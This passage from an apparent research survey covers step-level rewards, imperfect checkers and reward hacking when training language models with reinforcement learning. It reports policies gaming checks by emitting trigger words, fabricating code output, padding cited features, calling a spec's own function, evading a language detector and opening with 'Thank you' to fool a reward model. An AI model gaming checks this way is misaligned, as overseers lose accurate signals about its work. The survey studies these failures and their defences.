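Step rewards raised the average by 1.4 points over outcome rewards, but much of that gain came from mathematics, which all three copies had trained on. The average gain on the other three tests was 0.7 points, all of it from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The science score didn't change and the MMLU-Pro score fell. Each column comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be chance.

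The policy also did better in two simulated environments that require many actions in a row. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, its success rate was 16.1 percent with step rewards and 11.0 percent with outcome rewards. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its partial credit rose from 32.8 to 42.0 percent, but the policy completed barely 1 percent of the tasks.

In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to handle customer service for an airline and a retailer. No program could compute the best action, so a stronger language model suggested actions instead. On new tasks in the same two areas, the policy's success rate was about 12 points higher than with outcome rewards. In telecoms, which it had not trained on, it succeeded in 22.5 percent of attempts, up from 20.2 percent before training. But the share of telecoms tasks it solved in all three attempts fell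 from 7.0 to 4.4 percent.

### Carefulness and domain judgment

Two skills could transfer from checkable steps to other steps. One is general carefulness, which includes noticing that a step doesn't follow, contradicts something earlier or lacks a justification. The other is domain judgment, such as knowing when air resistance matters or whether the results of a trial in adults apply to a child. The experiments give fairly good evidence that carefulness transfers and very little that domain judgment does.

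FoVer's clearest success came from careful checking. In one problem, a witness saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the solver has to work out when she could have visited an art show. The solution answered "11am to 2pm". The untrained Llama model scored that step 0.94, and the FoVer version scored it 0.06. Nothing in the training data was about schedules, but catching the mistake only requires comparing the answer with the facts in the question. The other tasks on which FoVer and the puzzle training helped most also supply all the information and require the solver to keep track of it.

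Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested domain judgment more directly in *VersaPRM* by applying mathematics process reward models (PRMs) to other subjects. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each of up to 150 MMLU-Pro questions per subject. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy from weighting the majority vote by PRM scores.

| Subject | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd |
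|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| Physics | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Psychology | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Law | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Philosophy | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Biology | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| History | +0.2 | +0.7 |

The PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation but hardly at all in others. Even the gains in physics and chemistry may come from catching calculation errors rather than from judging the science.

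Labels from the subject itself helped much more. Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics PRM further on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. A 70-billion-parameter model, given the correct answers, had labelled the solutions. The researchers estimate that only about 75 percent of the solutions have correct labels. In law, the resulting PRM still beat majority voting by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

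A judge can also become stricter without getting better at judging content. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23 to 54 percent. They also tested the judge on solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. The share of accepted solutions with right answers barely changed, from 60 to 63 percent, but the share of right-answer solutions that the judge accepted fell from 67 to 17 percent.

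Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mainly learned to spot missing justifications and accept fewer proofs, not to reason better about the mathematics. One of their comparisons supports this, since the same model reached 58 percent on the proofs and 65 percent on the numerical problems with different instructions and no training.

Carefulness could still help with some steps that no program can check. A judge that compares each step with the problem statement could catch the missing friction in version (e) of the block problem without knowing much physics. But if the problem were about a fast table-tennis ball and didn't mention air, the judge would have to know that air resistance matters.

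Dong and colleagues' physics labels separate calculation errors from mistakes in the physics, so they would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a PRM only on the calculation errors and then measure how many of the physics mistakes it catches. None of the experiments described here did this.

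## How optimisation exploits what the checks leave out

Training on checkable steps may have no effect on the other steps, or it can make them worse if the policy can earn more reward by giving up some quality that no check measures.

### Two theorems about incomplete rewards

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values several attributes of the world but can reward an AI system for only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is better, that all attributes draw on a limited resource, and that the system keeps optimising until the reward is as high as possible.

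Their first theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the system would not yet have settled.

The minimum might still be tolerable. The second theorem covers cases where any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. For any level of true value, however low, one of the possible states that reach it has the highest reward. The system can raise the reward further by again trading a little of an unrewarded attribute for a rewarded one. The highest rewards therefore lie in states below that level, provided the unrewarded attribute can fall far enough.

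Their example has four attributes. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the reward counts only two of the attributes, which both start at 1, while the other two start at 7, and none can go below zero.

| Stage | Rewarded attributes | Unrewarded attributes | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
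| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete reward helps at first, near the starting point, if the reward covers the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource and the system wastes nothing.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result about pay. In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores or encourage curiosity. Without a bonus, the employee does some of both. The employer can add a bonus in proportion to measured performance. The full model also includes random measurement error and an employee who dislikes risk, but the main point holds without them.

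Let x and y be the changes in effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let the burden on the employee be ½x² + ½y² + cxy. If c is positive, extra effort on one task makes the other harder. With a bonus of α per unit of x, the employee does best when x + cy = α and y + cx = 0. This gives

x = α/(1 − c²) and y = −cx.

If the two tasks are worth B₁ and B₂ per unit to the employer, who has to compensate the employee for the burden, the best bonus is α = B₁ − cB₂. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and c = 0.5, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer can measure the first task perfectly. A bonus of 1 would raise x by 1.33 and lower y by 0.67. The gain and loss in value would cancel out, and the employer would still have to pay for the extra burden.

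*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this kind of economics to AI. It argues that developers, like employers, routinely can't specify everything they want, so they should design rewards assuming that some mismatch with their goals will remain.

### Do algebra and modelling compete?

Both results depend on competition between the attributes. If c is −0.5 in the example above, work on the measured task makes the other one easier. The best bonus is then 2, and it raises both kinds of effort, x by 2.67 and y by 1.33. Correct algebra may well support correct modelling in this way, because a solver who writes out every force to get the equations right is less likely to forget one.

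But a wrong model can make the algebra easier. In version (e) of the block problem, the solver ignores the friction under the spring. Including it would add a term μmgx to line 4 and turn the last step into a quadratic equation. Suppose a policy gets the algebra right 95 percent of the time without that term and 80 percent of the time with it. A reward of 1 for correct algebra then averages 0.95 for the wrong model and 0.80 for the right one. The reward therefore favours the wrong model, even though algebra and modelling don't draw on a shared, limited resource. An answer key would remove this advantage only if its tolerance were tight enough to reject version (e).

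So the theorems don't settle the question for scientific reasoning. The sign of c probably differs between problems, and nobody seems to have measured it for physics solutions.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Random errors in a checker generally do little harm and mostly just slow learning, because a policy can't do anything to cause them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions still improved its accuracy on MATH-500 from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were right. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30 percent, and in another study, reversing the reward for just 10 percent of individual responses lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

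A partial check's false accepts depend on what the step says, so a policy can learn to produce them. Across the 58 studies in the survey, how often the checker makes an error matters less than whether the policy can find that error and trigger it repeatedly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of flawed checkers using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters that initially got about 20 percent right. In some runs, the checker also accepted any response that contained a particular word. According to the survey, final accuracy was 85.6 percent with an accurate checker, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was "python".

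The two words changed the policy's behaviour in different ways. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output containing an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an accurate checker. In the earlier group of 16 solutions with four correct, each correct solution had an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. A trigger that appears in two correct solutions and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of about +1.0, and a trigger that appears only in wrong ones has −0.6. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually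 disappeared.

For a partial check, the mistake itself is the trigger. Mixing up h and d always gives a wrong solution to the block problem, so this mistake has the lowest possible conditional advantage. If the arithmetic results also hold here, the outcome depends on how often the policy mixes up such quantities before training.

Numerical tolerances, which nearly every physics checker needs, can also stop a model from improving. When Egashira and colleagues accepted answers close to the right one, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer by about the 50th training update, and learning stalled. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer gave worse results, even though that checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers. The policy presumably learned to overshoot or undershoot, whichever the checker accepted.

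### Blind spots that many problems share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied how widely a checker repeats the same mistake. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others, but the rate of false accepts stayed constant.

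| | Wrong answers as a share of rewarded ones | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Same wrong answer for all problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The share before training was about 13 percent. All the problems train the same parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The second row averages ten runs, which ranged from 2 to 56 percent and had a median below the starting share. Whether training raised or lowered the share also depended on the learning rate, but the result was worse when problems had the wrong answer in common, at every learning rate where training was stable.

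If this holds in larger models, it is a problem for partial checks. A unit check, for example, can miss the same kind of error in every problem, because it ignores numerical factors.

Programming tests are more varied, since each suite misses different kinds of bugs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on ordinary test suites that accept some wrong programs with training on stricter ones. According to the survey, the ordinary suites raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 updates.

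Policies exploit fixed checks that test too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model is meant to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only the labels. In training, models learned to list the labels one by one, in one case on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found something similar with formal proofs. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote programs in Dafny, a language with software that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The average reward on test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But one specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the policy's program returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the policy's program called it. Tan's diagnosis rests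 on five logged problems, so the share of the gain that came from such shortcuts is unknown. Physics bounds can also be met by trivial answers, as when a spring compression of zero satisfies the energy bound in the block problem.

### An experiment with an exact measure of reasons

In most studies of reward hacking, researchers can only estimate the true quality of the reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute it. A short list of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can run the rules on all of them and find every smallest set of features that guarantees a given decision. A 4-billion-parameter policy states the decision and explains it by citing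 features.

The true score combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of the smallest sets.
- **Recall** is the share of the best-matching smallest set that the explanation cites.

The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the cited features' precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length and a wrong decision. Suppose three features guarantee the decision and the policy cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.55 before penalties. A *sufficiency* check, which tests only whether the cited features guarantee the decision, would give the same answer full marks.

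Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy with the exact score and with seven kinds of flawed reward. Before training, they used prepared explanations to measure each reward's *selection error*, the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from two runs.

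| Reward | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant additions | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
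| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.042 and 0.023 for two of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency reward, the policy learned to pad its answers with extra features. In the first run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On 96 test cases not used in training, the sufficiency reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The recall-only reward has a similar flaw and also led to padding.

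The outcome-only reward failed in another way. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group usually received the same reward, which left the policy with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 updates.

The noise affected more responses than one might expect from the survey. With ten features per case, misreading 15 percent of features at random leaves about 80 percent of responses with at least one misread feature. Even so, the policy did not learn to exploit the noise.

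Like the recall-only reward, PRISM-Physics doesn't penalise wrong formulas, so a policy trained on it could probably score higher by listing every formula that might be relevant.

### Predicting the damage before training

The audit needs no policy, so a developer could run it before spending anything on training. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of updates with a learning signal.

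Damage is the true score lost relative to training with the exact reward. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which on average score explanations too highly, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Scoring too high therefore did over twice as much harm as scoring too low by the same amount. A short trial run is enough to estimate the share of updates with a signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so they tested it on a second set with different software, two models and several training settings. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten of its runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. Optimistic rewards were again more harmful. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175. They tested several explanations for the gap,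 including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. The audit can apparently rank rewards by risk but can't predict how much a given reward will reduce quality.

In the second set, one policy also lost 0.094 under the outcome-only reward, about as much as under the sufficiency reward, while its measured reward stayed almost perfect. Padding initially did no measurable harm to a weaker model (0.017), but the harm rose to 0.087 after extra preparation raised the model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. More capable policies may therefore lose more to such flaws, though no model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters.

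The model also padded its citations on real access policies it had never seen. Citing nearly everything scores well on those policies, so this version had the highest F1 score of any, and only its low precision showed the problem.

### Exact answers and narrow skills

An exact check can still reward a method that works only on the training problems. *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the forces on the two supports of a loaded beam. A symbolic solver supplied the right answers. The 756 training questions described 189 beams, all with a support at each end and a single load.

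Two equations solve every problem of this type. The upward forces must equal the load, and the turning effects about any point must cancel. Suppose a 10 m beam carries a 12 N load 3 m from its left end. With supports at the ends, the right support carries 12 × 3/10 = 3.6 N. With supports at 1 m and 9 m, it carries 12 × (3 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 3 N. A policy that has learned only "load times position divided by length" gets full reward throughout training, but it gives 3.6 N in both cases.

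Hage and Buehler tested the model on 24 new beams. At its best, it got 20.8 percent right on a single attempt, up from 12.5 percent before training. The number of training questions it had seen affected the three kinds of beam differently:

- With one load and supports at the ends, single-attempt accuracy rose to 50 percent.
- With more loads, the share of beams solved at least once in seven attempts kept rising.
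- With moved supports, that share peaked after 80 to 120 questions and then fell.

Hage and Buehler conclude that the model learned solution templates instead of the equations, but the evidence is thin. Only 12 of the beams had moved supports, and the failed answer they print from the final model starts sensibly and then breaks down into nonsense in several languages, rather than misapplying a template. The model's scores on general mathematics tests also fell after about 200 questions, so prolonged training may have damaged the model. Either way, the training reward stayed roughly level while performance on the moved supports got worse, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the decline.

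### Do policies avoid statements that can be checked?

Rewarding the share of checked steps that pass can train a policy to be vague where it is often wrong. Suppose a solution contains four calculations that the policy gets right 95 percent of the time and one that it gets right 40 percent of the time. The average reward is (4 × 0.95 + 0.40)/5 = 0.84. Replacing the hard calculation with "after some algebra" raises the average to 0.95 without making any calculation more accurate. Padding the solution with trivial sums would also raise the average.

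Policies can learn to avoid a form of writing that a checker rejects. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the 7-billion-parameter policy inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, so the avoidance only delayed learning. Vague answers would be more harmful, because they leave out the content the check was meant to test.

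Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide indirect evidence that checkable content can disappear. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after:

- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off at each point and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it barely changes, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
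- **Sufficiency.** A second model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results, so a step checker would have almost nothing to test. On a geometry task, however, the reasoning had more explicit slopes and line equations after training. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

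The intermediate results disappeared in these runs because the reward did not depend on them. No program checked the steps, so the policy could not have been avoiding a check. A penalty for failed steps would further favour leaving steps out, while a reward for each correct step would favour including them. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to train with a step check and count the checkable statements during training.

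## Measures against reward hacking and their measured effects

A policy rewarded with scores from a learned process reward model (PRM) can also learn to write plans without solving the problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found this in some policies and tested two remedies: judging a solution by its worst step, and adding exact rewards on a small share of the problems.

### Exact rewards on some problems

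Instead of summing a step's own score and all later ones, as *VeriGate* does, Cheng and colleagues used the lowest of those scores and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. Suppose a PRM assigns these scores to version (d) of the block problem, which uses h instead of d in line 3:

| Line | PRM score | Credit by summing | Credit by worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
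| 3 (the mistake) | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the rewards for each line are summed, even a wrong line can get positive credit, because lines that look good follow it. Padding the solution with safe lines would raise the total further. When the solution is scored by its worst line instead, padding doesn't raise the score, and training discourages the mistake and the lines that led to it.

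The process reward model (PRM) had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. With summed credit, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the policy scored about 30 percent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 percent at the start. With worst-step credit, training stayed stable for over 200 updates. At about update 270, the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores regardless of whether a solution followed.

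Cheng and colleagues then supplied final answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The policy received an exact reward on those 800 and PRM scores on all 8,000. Training was about as stable as with an answer check alone. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
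| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

For the last policy, the paper gives 49.3 percent with the PRM only, but the five test scores beside it average 48.3. Most of this policy's 5-point gain from adding answers comes from one test, on which it solved nine more of 40 problems. The other two policies gained 2 to 3 points. The scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so the table doesn't show the damage from later hacking. The evidence that a few exact rewards stabilise training is stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy.

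When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward model's scores, training collapsed at update 365, even though the reward also included an answer check. Four updates earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer check accepted. Using a detector to give such responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

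Accurately checking a tenth of the problems may also be too little when the policy can easily exploit a flaw in the rest of the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on every tenth update, training was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau. Preventing a collapse required an accurate checker on every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

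All these tests score final answers in mathematics or arithmetic. They don't measure whether exact rewards improve the steps that no program checks.

### Correcting a learned score with random audits

People can judge steps that programs can't, but only a small number of them. A random sample makes those few judgments informative about all the steps. Suppose a PRM's mean score over all steps is 0.80. Reviewers examine 100 steps drawn at random, on which the PRM's mean score is 0.82 and the true mean is 0.70. The corrected estimate is

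mean learned score on all steps + (true mean − learned mean on audited steps) = 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The estimate is slightly below the audited mean of 0.70 because the sample happened to contain steps that the PRM rates a little above average. If the gap between the true and learned scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across steps, the standard error is 0.04, and the true mean probably lies between 0.60 and 0.76.

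Partial checks can't replace the random sample. Suppose a program can check 80 percent of the steps, and the PRM's mean score is 0.80 on both the checkable and the uncheckable steps. If the true means are 0.76 and 0.36 respectively, the overall true mean is 0.68. Correcting the PRM with the program's results alone gives 0.76, however many calculations the program checks.

The correction is useful for monitoring, but it can't fix a reward by itself. Subtracting 0.12 from every score has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO already subtracts the group average. To change what the policy learns, the audits have to change some responses' scores more than others.

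Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built such a correction and proved that developers need some information beyond the checker's verdicts. Suppose a checker accepts both version (d) and the correct solution to the block problem. The training records would be identical if version (d) were the correct one, so no program that uses only those records can determine with certainty which solution to discourage. More data from the same checker doesn't help, but knowledge of the task can if it rules out one of the possibilities.

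Their correction works as follows:

1. An auditor labels randomly chosen accepted responses as right or wrong.
2. The program uses the wrong ones to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more likely. If each response had a one-in-four chance of an audit, each audited error counts four times.
3. It removes the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
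4. It subtracts the rest from the ordinary update.

Because of the third step, the correction moves probability from accepted errors to correct responses and, for small updates, leaves the acceptance rate where it would have been without the correction. This assumes the checker never rejects a correct response.

The method was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check.

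| Training | Accepted | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | – | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | – | 97.2% |

This directly tests content that the checker ignored, and the effect is very large. But the hack was more likely to appear because the model had already learned from examples that included it, and easier to correct because a program supplied perfect audit labels. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would also be a lot of work for human reviewers. The 10,400-update run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, produced about 5.3 million solutions. If half had passed, auditing a quarter of those would have taken about 670,000 judgments, roughly nine times the number of solutions that people marked for *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

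Whether training improves correctness also depends on how common the hack is at the start. In a smaller simulation without audits, correctness rose along with the reward when 10 percent of accepted responses were initially errors, but fell throughout training when half were.

### Limiting search against an imperfect PRM

A PRM's errors can also lead to wrong solutions when the PRM guides a policy's search rather than its training. Such a search, like the one Zi and colleagues used, extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains that this favours the PRM's mistakes because the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one the PRM has overrated.

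Suppose a sound partial solution should score 1 and a hopeless one 0, and the PRM adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single hopeless candidate outscores the sound one about 8 percent of the time. At least one hopeless candidate outscores it 41 percent of the time when there are 15, and 62 percent of the time when there are 63. A wider search also produces more sound candidates, so whether widening helps depends on how often the policy writes them. Because the risk recurs at every step, a search that keeps one candidate and has a 5 percent chance of dropping the last sound one each time fails in 64 percent of 20-step solutions.

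Real PRM errors aren't independent, since a PRM that overrates one solution will probably overrate near-copies of it. Joo and Klabjan therefore penalize similarity when choosing which candidates to keep. Suppose the program can keep two of three partial solutions, where two are near-copies scored 0.90 and 0.88 and the third is a different solution scored 0.80. Ordinary search keeps the near-copies. With a large enough penalty, the program keeps the 0.90 solution and the different one, so a single PRM error is less likely to ruin both.

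The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 parallel solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PRM scores only finished solutions | 76.8% | 65.8% |
| PRM-guided search | 76.6% | 66.4% |
| PRM-guided search with the similarity penalty | 78.8% | 70.2% |

Without the penalty, guiding each step with the PRM was barely better than scoring finished solutions. The paper reports average improvements of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary guided search, but these are relative gains. A rise from 4.4 to 8.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, for example, counts as a doubling. In absolute terms, the average gains across four tests are 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the policy and the width of the search.

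*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) lets the search return to earlier steps, because small scoring errors compound. If a scorer overrates one of two equally good options by 10 percent at each of 100 steps, a solution containing only the overrated options becomes about 100 times as likely as it should be.

One method is a random walk through partial solutions that can add a step or delete the last one. The chance of adding a step depends on the policy's own probability and on the score of the longer solution, while the chance of deleting depends on the score of the current one. The walk therefore visits an overrated step more often, but is also more likely to turn back from it. These effects provably cancel among finished solutions if the final reward is exact and the step scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. Even without an exact final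 reward, the walk keeps errors from compounding, but some bias remains.

The guarantee requires a number of moves that grows at least as fast as the square of the solution's length, so the method generally takes more computation. The experiments used artificial sequences, balanced brackets and, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, test cases for Python functions. None involved scientific reasoning. Backtracking would also not correct an answer check that gives version (e) full marks.

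### Design rules and how far anyone has tested them

Four rules follow from the failures described so far. The table gives the closest test of each.

| Rule | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Keep some checks out of training | Tested in mathematics: an unused answer check exposed the hacking in Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run |
| Treat a missing check as missing | Several checkers do this, but none of the experiments described here compares it with the alternatives |
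| Reward coverage | Indirect: in the risk-of-bias experiments, rewarding the right questions as well as the final rating added 1.6 points |
| Send reviewers to unchecked steps | Indirect: labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse when the problems were targeted, but not when they were random |

**Keeping checks out of training.** A rising training reward is a warning sign if results on a held-out check get worse. In the PRM-only run, the share of right answers dropped sharply at update 270 as the PRM's scores rose. A held-out check is useful only if it catches mistakes that the training checks miss. If the reward uses units and algebra, a held-out energy balance would miss version (d), but a test that shrinks the rough patch to zero would catch it. A held-out check also loses its value if the developer keeps changing the reward until the check improves, because the process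 then optimises against the check. Developers can run a selection-error audit before training, but a held-out check can also detect exploits that emerge later.

Detecting reward hacking doesn't stop it, but closing a known loophole can. In the logic benchmark, for example, the checker accepted lists of labels in place of a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that a stricter checker, which also tests a relabelled version of the problem, kept the training reward close to the true reward. They found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

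**Missing checks and coverage.** Leaving unchecked steps out of the score still lets a policy gain by being vague. Multiplying the pass rate by coverage, the fraction of steps checked, penalizes vagueness but also rewards deleting unchecked steps. The block solution scores 4/4 × 4/5 = 0.80. Changing line 3 to "friction takes some of the energy" lowers the score to 3/3 × 3/5 = 0.60, but deleting line 1, the statement of assumptions, from the original solution raises it from 0.80 to 1.00.

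A fixed list of required results avoids this problem. Suppose the list for the block problem contains the starting energy, the friction loss, the spring energy and the compression, and the reward is the share of these that appear in the solution and pass the checks. The original solution gets 4/4 with or without line 1, the vague one gets 3/4, and trivial sums add nothing to the reward. Someone has to write the list for each type of problem, and version (d) still gets full marks if the checks miss its mistake. Gating a learned score on such checks would have the same limitation.

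**Reviewing unchecked steps.** If the checks can't test 20 percent of the steps, 100 random audits will include about 20 of those steps. Sending 80 of the 100 audits to them instead halves the standard error of their estimated accuracy. The overall estimate stays unbiased if every step has a known, nonzero chance of review and each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Some audits must therefore go to steps that passed a check, or the estimate will miss wrong steps that the check accepted.

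The evidence for targeting comes from mathematics experiments and concerns which problems to label, not which steps within a solution. In those experiments, the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key for problems without labels.

### Would a random reward have done as well?

An increase in accuracy after training does not prove that the policy learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

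Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gains from spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that the cap on how much any one update counts favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Others suspect memorisation. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of them, against 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly made arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training on spurious rewards activates stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the strength of the model and also reports them outside the Qwen family.

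Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic and two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved shortly before and after its developers switched to more task-focused training data. Both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. In 16 runs on responses from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Results varied widely between runs, so a single run with a random reward would be a poor control.

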